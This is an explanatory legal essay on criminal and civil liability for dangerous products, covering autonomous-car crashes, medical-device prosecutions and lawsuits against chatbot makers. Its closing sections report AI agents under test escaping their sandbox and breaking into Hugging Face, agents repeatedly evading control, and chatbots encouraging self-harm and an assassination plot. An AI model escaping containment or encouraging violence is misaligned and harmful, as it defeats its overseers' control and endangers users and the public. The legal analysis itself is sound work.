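Arizona's governor took Uber's self-driving test cars off the state's roads by suspending testing eight days after one of them killed a pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018. The criminal decisions came later. A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the car's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

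In December 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad left a freeway in Gardena, California, in a Tesla with Autopilot on, ran a red light and hit a Honda, killing Gilberto Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Los Angeles prosecutors charged him with vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest and received two years' probation in 2023. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla, although the Justice Department was separately looking into the company's claims about Autopilot.

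Mark Geistfeld, a law professor, was surprised by the charges against Riad because American prosecutors seldom bring criminal cases over crashes unless the driver was drunk (NYU Law's *In a Q&A, Mark Geistfeld examines the first criminal prosecution*). He thought a conviction for simply relying on driver assistance would be a sharp break with the past. Robert Blecker, another law professor, thought the Justice Department's inquiry could help Riad, who could say that he had believed Tesla's advertising (Insurance Journal's *Tesla Manslaughter Trial Hinges on Question of ‘Man vs Machine’*). Because of Riad's plea, no jury considered that defence.

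Drivers are easier to charge than manufacturers. A driver's mistake takes a few seconds, and cameras or phone records may capture it, while the decisions behind the software involve many people over several years. But prosecutors who look only at the driver can convict the wrong person, as Steinzor's two examples show. Koua Fong Lee served two and a half years of an eight-year sentence for a crash that killed three people in Minnesota. He had always said that his Toyota would not stop, and a court freed him after Toyota's recalls drew attention to his account. Candice Anderson pleaded guilty over her fiancé's death in a GM car with a faulty ignition switch, and spent five years on probation. GM disclosed the defect years after her case ended. If it had done so when its engineers first heard of cars stalling, she would have had a defence.

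### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) puts more of the criminal risk on companies. A person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is on. A company must take responsibility for each authorised vehicle, and it commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or withholds information it has to provide. Information is relevant to safety if it would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel.

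Prosecutors do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive, and it is up to the company to prove that it took all reasonable precautions. Individuals face up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. This is closer to what Cosentino wanted in Indiana, because the punishment reflects the injury as well as the lie. The higher maximum would not have applied in the case of the woman Cruise's car dragged, since the false report came after she was hurt, but it could have applied if the same fault had later injured someone else.

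A senior manager is guilty along with the company if they consented to the offence or connived in it. The government may also require a company to nominate an individual responsible for the information, and that person commits the offence too unless they can prove they took all reasonable precautions.

These offences cover only authorised self-driving vehicles and their operators. They would not apply to a carmaker that hid a fault in driver assistance, but the marketing offences would. From January 2027, a company may not use "self-driving", "driverless" or several similar terms to sell a car that the government has not authorised or listed as self-driving. "Automated" and "autonomous" remain lawful for describing a single feature, such as autonomous emergency braking, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026).

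A broader offence covers any business communication likely to confuse people about whether an unauthorised car can drive itself. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles*, it applies to terms that are not on the restricted list, such as "robotaxi" and "AI driver". "Autopilot" isn't on the list either, so a prosecutor would have to show that its use was likely to confuse people.

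Both marketing offences carry up to two years in prison, and a director or manager can be guilty through neglect alone. A company can commit either offence from anywhere in the world. California's licensing agency had to hold a hearing and threaten a suspension before Tesla dropped the name "Autopilot", while a British court will be able to stop an advertisement by injunction. Under a separate law, Britain's competition authority can, without going to court first, fine a company up to 10 percent of its global turnover for misleading consumers.

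None of the safety-information or marketing offences in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is in force yet. The marketing offences begin on 7 January 2027. The Act's official text, current to June 2026, still marked the part on safety information as prospective, with no start date. At the end of July the government had not responded to its consultation on how that part should work, although rules on permits for self-driving passenger services had been in force since May, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). A company that misled the government about a self-driving car today could be prosecuted only for older, more general offences.

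### Do settlements deter without convicted executives?

Steinzor argues that carmakers have come to see civil penalties and damages as routine costs of doing business. NHTSA fined GM $35 million, the legal maximum at the time, for reporting the switch defect late, when the company was spending about $3 billion on recalls in half a year. A company that finds a defect may have to pay for a recall, so it has a financial reason not to look for one. She thinks executives will set up early warning systems only if they personally risk prison.

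Some evidence from inside Toyota supports her. After a meeting with NHTSA in 2010, one employee reportedly exclaimed, "Someone will go to jail if lies are repeatedly told." People there had evidently thought about the possibility of prison, but no one was imprisoned. Boeing is a stronger example, because it admitted a crime, promised to reform, and, in the Justice Department's judgment, broke that promise within three and a half years.

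Defenders of these agreements usually cite the collapse of Arthur Andersen, but Steinzor answers that the firm's clients were already leaving because of the Enron scandal before it was indicted. The harder objection to her proposal is that prosecutors may not be able to convict anyone. The jury acquitted Forkner, and Takata's executives stayed in Japan. Wire fraud requires an intent to deceive, and in a large company the engineer who understands the fault, the manager who decides against a recall and the spokesperson who reassures the public may be different people.

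Prosecutors can also charge people who are too junior. Steinzor thinks DeGiorgio should have faced felony charges, but she doubts that prosecuting him alone would change the industry, because GM's lawyers and other engineers had also failed to act on the stalling. In the Volkswagen case, an American court sentenced the engineer James Liang to 40 months in prison and the compliance manager Oliver Schmidt to seven years. American prosecutors charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018, but he remained in Germany.

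Britain's nominated individual would remove some of this uncertainty, because the company would have to name the responsible person before anything went wrong. That person must agree to the role and would have a strong reason to insist on seeing the crash data. But if companies can nominate a compliance officer with no power to delay a launch, the executives who decide when to launch would be liable only if prosecutors could prove that they consented or connived.

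## Criminal cases over unsafe medical devices

American device law already treats managers much like Britain's nominated individual. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company commits a crime if it ships a device that does not meet the law's requirements. A jury can also convict a manager who had the power to stop the shipment, even without proof that the manager knew about it. In fraud cases, by contrast, prosecutors must prove intent to deceive, as they had to in the case against the founder of Theranos.

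### Selling the device is the offence

The Act forbids companies to ship an "adulterated" or "misbranded" device across state lines. These terms cover missing permission as well as contamination and false labels. In *United States v. Facteau* (2023), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, explained that a high-risk device sold without the approval it needs is adulterated, even if it works perfectly. A device is misbranded if its maker has not given the FDA a notice the law requires. Both terms apply if a maker gets clearance for one use and then sells the device for a substantially different one.

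Shipping such a device is a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in prison. Food Safety News' *Publisher's Platform* (2025) calls it one of the few federal crimes that require no proof of the defendant's state of mind. The offence becomes a felony if the defendant intended to defraud or mislead, or already has a conviction under the Act.

Suppose the FDA clears a program to measure lung nodules, and the maker's sales staff pitch it as a way to decide which nodules are cancerous. Prosecutors would have to show that the maker intended the new use and shipped the software without a new clearance, but not that the program gave a wrong answer or that anyone lied. An update that changed the software's purpose could expose the maker to the same charge, although a 2022 law lets makers agree with the FDA in advance on some future changes.

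### The responsible corporate officer

The Supreme Court extended this crime to individual managers in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Nobody showed that he knew anything was wrong with the shipments. The Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four and held that the offence covers anyone with "a responsible share" in the illegal transaction.

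*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the rule to an officer of a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees, and FDA inspectors had found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had delegated the problem to people he trusted. The Court upheld his conviction, for which he had been fined $250. It held that the government must show that the officer had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and failed to do so. An officer who was powerless to prevent it has a defence.

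Many lawyers find this unfair, because criminal punishment normally requires some personal fault. Judge Allison Burroughs, who presided over the trial of two executives of the device maker Acclarent, followed *Park* but had doubts. In a footnote quoted in DLA Piper's *Four years later, federal court upholds convictions but harshly criticizes off-label prosecutions* (2020), she wrote that "there is something troubling about a criminal conviction based on strict liability" when the accused may have had no idea what people far below them in the company were doing.

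The Supreme Court answered in *Dotterweich* that someone has to bear the risk of a bad product, and executives can at least find out what their company is shipping, while the public cannot. *Park* also exempts officers who were powerless to prevent the violation. These arguments justify a $250 fine more easily than a prison sentence. But in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg producers whose eggs had spread salmonella, although prosecutors had no evidence that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

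In the device cases, the objection has had less force, because prosecutors picked executives who were close to the conduct.

### Guidant's defibrillators

Guidant made implantable defibrillators, which monitor the heartbeat and deliver a shock when the rhythm becomes dangerous, and three of its models could short-circuit. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Sentenced for Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems*, Guidant disclosed information in June 2005 that it had held for 10 months, and only after three deaths. It had stopped shipping one model because of the danger, yet hundreds of the defective units were still implanted. Guidant advised its sales staff to tell doctors that "nothing was broken", and it told the FDA that its changes to the device were process improvements and did not correct a safety flaw.

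Prosecutors investigated Guidant for four years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Pleads Guilty for Not Reporting Defibrillator Safety Problems*. The company pleaded guilty to two misdemeanours in April 2010. Judge Donovan Frank at first rejected the plea deal, partly because it did not include probation, as MPR News' *Judge adds probation to $296M fine in Guidant device plea deal* (2011) reported. He accepted it in January 2011 after adding three years' probation, with quarterly reports and unannounced inspections of the company's records.

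Guidant paid a fine of about $254 million and forfeited another $42 million. Boston Scientific had bought the company in 2006 for about $27 billion, so the total penalty was roughly 1 percent of the purchase price. Prosecutors charged no individuals.

### Synthes and its "test market"

Four executives of Synthes, which makes products for repairing bones, went to prison. Synthes wanted surgeons to use Norian XR, a bone cement made by its subsidiary Norian, on spinal fractures, which are common in elderly people. The FDA-cleared label warned against this use. Pilot studies had shown that the cement made human blood clot in a test tube, and that in a pig the clots lodged in the lungs.

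To test the device legally, the company needed the FDA's permission to run a clinical trial. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *International Medical Device Maker Agrees to Plead Guilty* (2010), it instead ran a "test market", training about 52 surgeons and planning to use their results to persuade others. One of its own consultants had warned that this would amount to human experimentation. Three patients died on the operating table. After the third death, in January 2004, the company considered a recall but decided against it because it would have had to tell the FDA about the deaths. Employees then misled an FDA inspector.

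In October 2010 Norian agreed to plead guilty to a felony conspiracy and 110 misdemeanours, and to pay $22.5 million, the legal maximum. Synthes agreed to plead guilty to one misdemeanour and pay $669,800. The four executives each pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour as responsible corporate officers and paid a $100,000 fine. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Executives of International Medical Device Maker Sentenced to Prison* (2011), Michael Huggins and Thomas Higgins received nine months in prison and John Walsh, who had managed regulatory affairs, received five. Richard Bohner received eight months.

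Judge Legrome Davis treated the former Synthes executives as decision-makers rather than distant managers. When he sentenced Bohner, he said the case differed from the usual prosecution under *Park* because the people who had made the decisions were the ones in court (*Fourth ex-Synthes executive sentenced in illegal use of bone cements*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2011). By contrast, the law firm Holland & Knight (2011) described the same defendants as having pleaded guilty merely because they "happened to be at the helm".

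The law firm's description matches the charge but not the facts, which the judge described accurately. This gap between the charge and the facts raises a narrower fairness problem than the one in *Park*. The executives admitted to a crime that requires no knowledge, and the judge then found, under the lower standard of proof used at sentencing, that they had known and taken part. No jury decided whether they had, though that finding seems to be why they went to prison. The one-year maximum sentence limits the harm, and they could have refused the deal and gone to trial.

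### Exclusion from federal health programmes

The most powerful threat against a device company is exclusion from Medicare, Medicaid and other federal health programmes. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) can exclude a company, and must do so after certain convictions, normally for at least five years. The programmes then stop paying for anything the company makes. Hospitals treat many Medicare patients and won't stock an implant they can't bill for, so exclusion can end a device business even if no court orders the product off the market.

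Norian faced mandatory exclusion. Synthes, its parent company, avoided exclusion for the rest of the group by agreeing to sell all of Norian's assets and to follow a five-year compliance plan called a corporate integrity agreement. If Synthes broke either promise, the inspector general could move to exclude it as well. The division of charges also protected Synthes, because the felony charge went to Norian.

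The forced sale did not cost Synthes very much. The Inquirer reported that Kensey Nash bought Norian in May 2011 for about as much as Synthes had paid to settle the criminal charges. Synthes's owners had agreed to sell the whole group to Johnson & Johnson for $21.3 billion.

Exclusion can also end an individual's career. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Frederick, an affiliate of the maker of the opioid OxyContin, pleaded guilty to misdemeanour misbranding as responsible officers, and HHS later excluded them for 12 years. In 2012 an appeals court ruled that HHS could exclude people over such a misdemeanour but had to justify the length of the exclusion.

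A device company therefore has strong reasons not to go to trial. A conviction may end its main source of revenue, while in a settlement it can usually get a promise that the inspector general won't exclude it. Most cases against companies end in negotiated pleas or agreements, so courts mainly test the law when individuals fight their charges. The threat of exclusion is weaker against a large company whose products hospitals can't easily replace, because excluding it would hurt patients. It would have little effect on a company that sells a health chatbot directly to consumers, since no federal programme pays for it.

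### Acclarent's sinus device

Before it sold the TruDi navigation system, Acclarent made the Stratus, a small balloon with tiny holes that surgeons placed in a patient's sinuses. In 2006 the FDA cleared it to hold the sinus open after surgery and moisten it with saline. But Acclarent had designed the holes for Kenalog, a thick steroid, and saline ran straight out. In 2007 the FDA refused to widen the clearance without a new application. Acclarent never finished a study that could have supported one, but it launched the product in 2008 anyway. It taught surgeons to fill the balloon with the steroid, or with coffee creamer that looked like it. Sales reached $33.5 million by 2011.

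In April 2015 a grand jury charged William Facteau, the former chief executive, and Patrick Fabian, the former head of sales, with fraud and device crimes. After a 30-day trial in 2016, the jury acquitted them of conspiracy and wire fraud. It convicted both on ten counts of shipping an adulterated or misbranded device, but found no intent to defraud or mislead, so all ten were misdemeanours. The judge fined Facteau $1 million, the maximum, and Fabian $500,000. Their prison terms were limited to time served, according to *U.S. v. Facteau*, a review by the Food and Drug Law Institute. The First Circuit upheld the convictions in December 2023, more than 15 years after the device's launch.

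The case shows how much easier the device offence is to prove than fraud. The jury acquitted on every charge that required dishonesty but convicted on the device charges, which did not, based on the same evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation's *United States v. Facteau* (2023) argues that this outcome was unjust because the jury had found no false or misleading statements.

The executives' best argument was that their convictions violated their right to free speech. Doctors may lawfully use a cleared device for other purposes, so the executives argued that telling doctors the truth about those uses should not be a crime. In 2012 another federal appeals court had overturned a drug salesman's conviction because prosecutors had in effect punished him for promoting an unapproved use. The First Circuit answered that prosecutors in this case had used the executives' statements only as evidence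 of what the device was for, alongside its design, its development history and the company's internal plans.

That reasoning would apply to AI companies too. If the FDA clears a program as an aid for sorting scans, prosecutors could use the training data, the product roadmap and the sales scripts to prove that its maker always meant it to diagnose.

### Practice Fusion's paid alerts

Practice Fusion sold software that doctors use to keep patient records. It also showed alerts during appointments that suggested what the doctor might do. A drug company paid nearly $1 million for an alert about pain, which its marketing department helped design. Both companies expected the alert to increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids. Under this and similar deals, drug companies chose the medical guidelines behind the alerts, set the criteria for showing them, and sometimes wrote the text, according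 to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. Doctors wrote numerous prescriptions after seeing such alerts between 2014 and 2019.

In January 2020 Practice Fusion admitted to taking kickbacks for the opioid alert. It agreed to pay $145 million, including about $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture, with the rest settling civil claims. Those claims covered 13 other paid alerts and an allegation that the company had obtained federal certification by claiming its software could export patient records in a standard form when several versions could not.

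Prosecutors deferred the criminal case, which spared Practice Fusion a conviction and the mandatory exclusion that would have followed. The company had to publish documents about its conduct and get an independent body's approval for any sponsored alert before doctors saw it. The approval requirement went further than most criminal settlements because it changed how the software worked.

Kickback prosecutions are the closest precedent for AI that advises doctors, and they would fit a company that took money to tilt a model's recommendations. Prosecutors would not need to prove that any patient suffered or that the advice was wrong, only that the company knowingly took payment to influence prescribing. This approach is much less useful if a model recommends too many opioids because of poor training data rather than payment. Device law might not help either, because under a 2016 statute, some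 software that advises doctors is not a device if they can check the basis for its recommendations themselves.

### What left the market

| Case | What happened to the product | Criminal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Guidant | Company disclosed the defect in June 2005 | Company sentenced in January 2011 |
| Synthes and Norian | Marketing for spinal fractures ended after the third death, in January 2004; Synthes sold Norian in May 2011 | Company pleas agreed in October 2010; executives sentenced in late 2011 |
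| Acclarent | Sales ended by May 2013, and the company gave up its clearances | Executives convicted in July 2016 |
| Practice Fusion | Software stayed in use; paid alerts needed outside approval | Deferred prosecution in January 2020 |

The Stratus is the only product in the table that left the market entirely, almost two years before the indictment. Acclarent also paid $18 million to settle a whistleblower's suit, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Johnson & Johnson Subsidiary Acclarent Inc. Pays Government $18 Million*. The civil claims and the criminal investigation may have influenced the decision to withdraw the device, though the department's account does not include the company's reasons.

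Norian is the only case in which a company lost a line of business because of a conviction, but the new owner could still sell the cement for its cleared uses. The remedy separated the product from the people who had misused it, much as Nikola's trucks continued without its founder.

### Fewer strict-liability cases as a matter of policy

*Executive Order 14294* (2025), which President Trump signed on 9 May, declares strict-liability offences "generally disfavored". It directs agencies to consider civil penalties first and prosecutors to concentrate on people who knew that their conduct was unlawful. The order takes the opposite approach to *Park*, in which the Court made knowledge irrelevant.

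Its legal reach is narrower than its tone suggests. It covers federal regulations that carry criminal penalties, but the device crime is in a statute, which only Congress can change. In practice the two overlap, because FDA regulations often determine whether a device is adulterated. One such regulation required Acclarent to seek a new clearance. HHS (2026), the health department's report on its criminal offences, lists seven strict-liability offences that the FDA enforces. The department promised to look for alternatives and to give priority to intentional misconduct.

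The policy may still do little to reassure device executives. Agencies deciding whether to refer a case to prosecutors are to weigh the harm, the possible profit, the suspect's expertise and any sign that the suspect knew the rules. A device company's managers usually have expert knowledge and a regulatory staff. The policy may not last, either. President Biden revoked an earlier version in May 2021, months after President Trump signed it, according to Sidley's *Strict Liability in the Crosshairs* (2025). Prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so the next administration could prosecute conduct that occurred under this one.

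In September 2025, the Justice Department also closed its Consumer Protection Branch, the office with the most expertise in this law. The branch had about 215 staff when Lynch's *US Justice Department unit for drug and food safety cases being disbanded* (2025) reported the plan. A new civil branch took over much of its work, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Launches New “Enforcement & Affirmative Litigation Branch,” Replacing Consumer Protection Branch* (2025). More than 50 prosecutors from the closed branch moved to the Criminal Division's Fraud Section that November, and over 20 of them joined a new Health and Safety Unit, according to JD Supra's *DOJ Fraud Section 2025 Year-in-Review*. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026) reports that many experienced lawyers and investigators left both the department and the FDA in 2025.

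The move could increase device prosecutions, because the Fraud Section has more resources, or reduce them, because its lawyers specialise in proving deceit. The published numbers do not show which. The section charged 265 people in 2025 and convicted 235, according to JD Supra's *Takeaways From DOJ Fraud Section’s 2025 Year in Review*, but these totals cover every kind of fraud. Of the roughly $1 billion it reported from corporate cases, nearly 85 percent came from the Boeing agreement and a civil settlement that predated the new unit, according to JD Supra's *DOJ’s Fraud Section Results for 2025 Signal Increased Enforcement Risk*.

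Individual cases suggest that prosecutors still use the Act, mostly in cases about drugs and food. In October 2026 Gary Becker, who ran ScriptSourcing, pleaded guilty to causing shipments of misbranded drugs, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *ScriptSourcing and CEO Plead Guilty, Others Indicted* (2026). In November 2025 the infant-formula seller Able Groupe pleaded guilty to a felony under the Act and admitted that it intended to defraud or mislead, according to JD Supra's *Back to the Hive*. In a billing fraud case, a former executive received 18 months in prison for helping to run a $450 million scheme that used software to create false prescriptions for orthopaedic braces, according to Law360's *Healthcare VP Gets 18 Months In $450M Medicare Scheme*.

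The main device case of the period was largely civil. The government alleged that Aesculap, a maker of surgical implants, sold an artificial knee for nearly 13 years while knowing that it tended to come loose early, requiring patients to have a second operation. In November 2025 the company agreed to pay $38.5 million to settle these and related civil claims without a finding of liability, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Aesculap Implant Systems Agrees to Pay $38.5M*. It had stopped selling its knee implants in the United States by April 2024.

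The criminal part of the deal was a non-prosecution agreement over a surgical drill and a sterilising container, not the knee implant. Aesculap had sold both products in 2017 without clearance because an employee had forged the FDA's paperwork. The employee went to prison. The settlement money went to the government and to two whistleblowers, who together received almost $4.5 million, so patients whose knee implants had loosened could get compensation only through their own lawsuits.

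## Suits, criminal investigations and withdrawal orders over chatbots and AI models

No American agency can order the recall of a general-purpose chatbot. The FDA has power over a chatbot only if it counts as a medical device, and NHTSA only if it is part of a car. Otherwise, anyone who wants a dangerous chatbot changed has to sue, persuade a prosecutor or ask for a new law.

The European Union comes closer to having a recall agency, because its AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Its AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that hacked outside organisations, but legal experts dispute whether the Act applies, according to *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), an article on the news site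 Bot Mutiny that cites Euronews.

### Two teenagers' deaths

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to fictional characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology. Character Technologies asked the federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected the chatbot's output.

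In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The alleged design faults included the lack of age checks and of a way to screen out indecent content. Conway also said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech.

Conway ruled only that Garcia's allegations, if true, could support a claim, and her ruling does not bind other courts. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York, on undisclosed terms. As a result, no jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

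Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without stopping the conversations. In an amended complaint, they accuse the company of deliberately weakening its rules on self-harm before his death. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

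The two complaints describe a different kind of defect from the one in *Benavides*, where Tesla's software failed to brake for a parked car. A companion chatbot may harm a vulnerable user by doing what its designers wanted, which is to keep the user talking. The families' lawyers therefore focus on features a company could change, such as age checks, alerts to parents and rules for ending a conversation.

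### What the companies changed

Both companies changed their products long before a trial. When Garcia sued, Character Technologies announced new warnings and a pop-up directing users to a suicide-prevention line. In November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, which amounted to withdrawing the main feature for them.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls a month later and began estimating users' ages in January 2026. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o, the model Adam had used, from ChatGPT, saying that few people still chose it.

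The suits were probably not the only reason for these changes. When Character Technologies announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors, the Federal Trade Commission was already examining companion chatbots, and senators had introduced a bill the day before to bar them for minors. The parental controls are easier to link to the Raines' suit because they followed it so closely. Neither court ordered any of the changes, so the companies could reverse them unless a confidential settlement forbids it.

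OpenAI and Character Technologies were able to make the changes quickly because they run their chatbots on their own servers. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT flatter users excessively, within days of releasing it and without any lawsuit.

### Florida's criminal investigation

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner with murder. A year later, after reviewing his conversations with ChatGPT, the state opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) bases the investigation on Florida law, under which anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges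 for murder".

OpenAI spokeswoman Kate Waters replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available online and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity" (Schneider (2026), in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*). She said the company had volunteered information to the police and was cooperating.

A person is guilty of aiding a crime only if they helped or encouraged it and intended it to happen. Even slight encouragement can count. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) cites an English case in which the court thought that replying "oh goody" to a man who announced he would kill his wife would be enough. It also describes Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot on the app Replika that he was an assassin and received the reply "I'm impressed". Chail was later caught with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence, intending to kill Queen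 Elizabeth. The sentencing judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime, but did not consider whether the app's maker was liable.

Intent is the hardest part of the Florida case to prove. In law a model has no mind, and a company's intent has to come from a person who works for it. Under the aiding theory, prosecutors would need to find someone at OpenAI who intended the shooting to happen, and Uthmeier has not accused anyone of that. A person who knowingly gives a killer publicly available information can still be guilty, so Waters' point about public information is more relevant to whether the answers made any difference to the attack.

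Florida's subpoena suggests another possible route, a charge of manslaughter by culpable negligence, which requires reckless disregard for human life but not intent to kill. The state asked for OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police, and for charts of the company's managers on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. These records might show that managers knew the company handled violent users badly and did nothing, which could fit the charge. Prosecutors would still have to prove that this failure caused the deaths, and jurors can be reluctant to convict a company of homicide, as they were in Ford's Pinto trial.

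Prosecutors had not announced any charges against OpenAI by early December 2026. The investigation was still under way on 8 September (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). That day Uthmeier proposed a state law with criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The proposal may mean that his office doubts existing law covers OpenAI's conduct.

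### Florida's civil suit

Uthmeier sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 without waiting for the criminal investigation to finish (Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). The suit also names the chief executive, Sam Altman. It accuses the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and of harming children, including by giving information to school shooters. Because it is a civil suit, Florida does not need to prove that anyone wanted the shooting to happen.

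In September, Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply until the case is decided. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the order would require OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safeguards, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and stop misrepresenting its safety and accuracy. Uthmeier also objects to features that make ChatGPT seem human, such as its use of "I", and to those that prolong conversations. If granted in full, the order would go further than any recall described so far, because it would also cover models that do not exist yet.

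Uthmeier argued that OpenAI's leaders had themselves called for slower development and "asked the government to tie them to the mast". His office is taking a much harder line with OpenAI than it took with Tesla in July, when it asked an appeals court to overturn the Miami verdict against the carmaker.

OpenAI replied that it had paused training its most capable models and was willing to work with states on rules for the whole industry. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and began after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Uthmeier filed Florida's motion eight days after the pause began, so the motion did not cause it. Wheatley's *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models* (2026) reports that OpenAI also scrapped a new model around the time of the filing.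 The judge had not ruled on the motion by mid-November.

People harmed in the shooting have also sued. In August a survivor filed a federal suit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). In one of the federal cases, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). This defence is stronger than the one it has against the Raines, because American law seldom requires a company to protect strangers from someone else's crime. In another filing, a widow argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If the court reaches that argument, it may have to answer the question Conway left open.

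Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). That order would be hard to enforce because researchers do not agree on how to tell whether a model is aligned.

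### California and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI had not released, so no customer could sue over them and there was no product to recall. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

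California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws. The first is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Bonta says OpenAI's assurances about safe testing were deceptive. The second is public nuisance law, which lets the state stop conduct that unreasonably interferes with the community's health, safety or property. A nuisance claim does not require a sale or a defect, so it can cover what a developer does inside its own laboratory.

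Bonta's main argument is that the attack was foreseeable. He alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The state only has to show that OpenAI should have expected some kind of escape, which counters the usual defence that nobody could have predicted what a model would do. Bonta says OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of obstructing his inquiry by handing over little beyond public material.

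He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state also seeks civil penalties. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. Other companies' failures may be a reason for new regulation, but they do not excuse OpenAI's.

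California has won a large nuisance case over a product before. Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint in 2000, but they did not settle until 2019, when they agreed to pay $305 million. Other states' courts are less receptive. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of lawful products. OpenAI will probably make a similar argument, but it is harder to apply to hacking another company.

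Other states are still investigating. Delaware's justice department has subpoenaed OpenAI, whose restructuring as a for-profit company it approved a year earlier, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). Alabama opened its own inquiry in August.

### The suit to stop frontier development

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits asked the same San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026)). The nonprofits also rely on the Unfair Competition Law and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. According to Bot Mutiny, they object to five practices, including developing AI that improves itself and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

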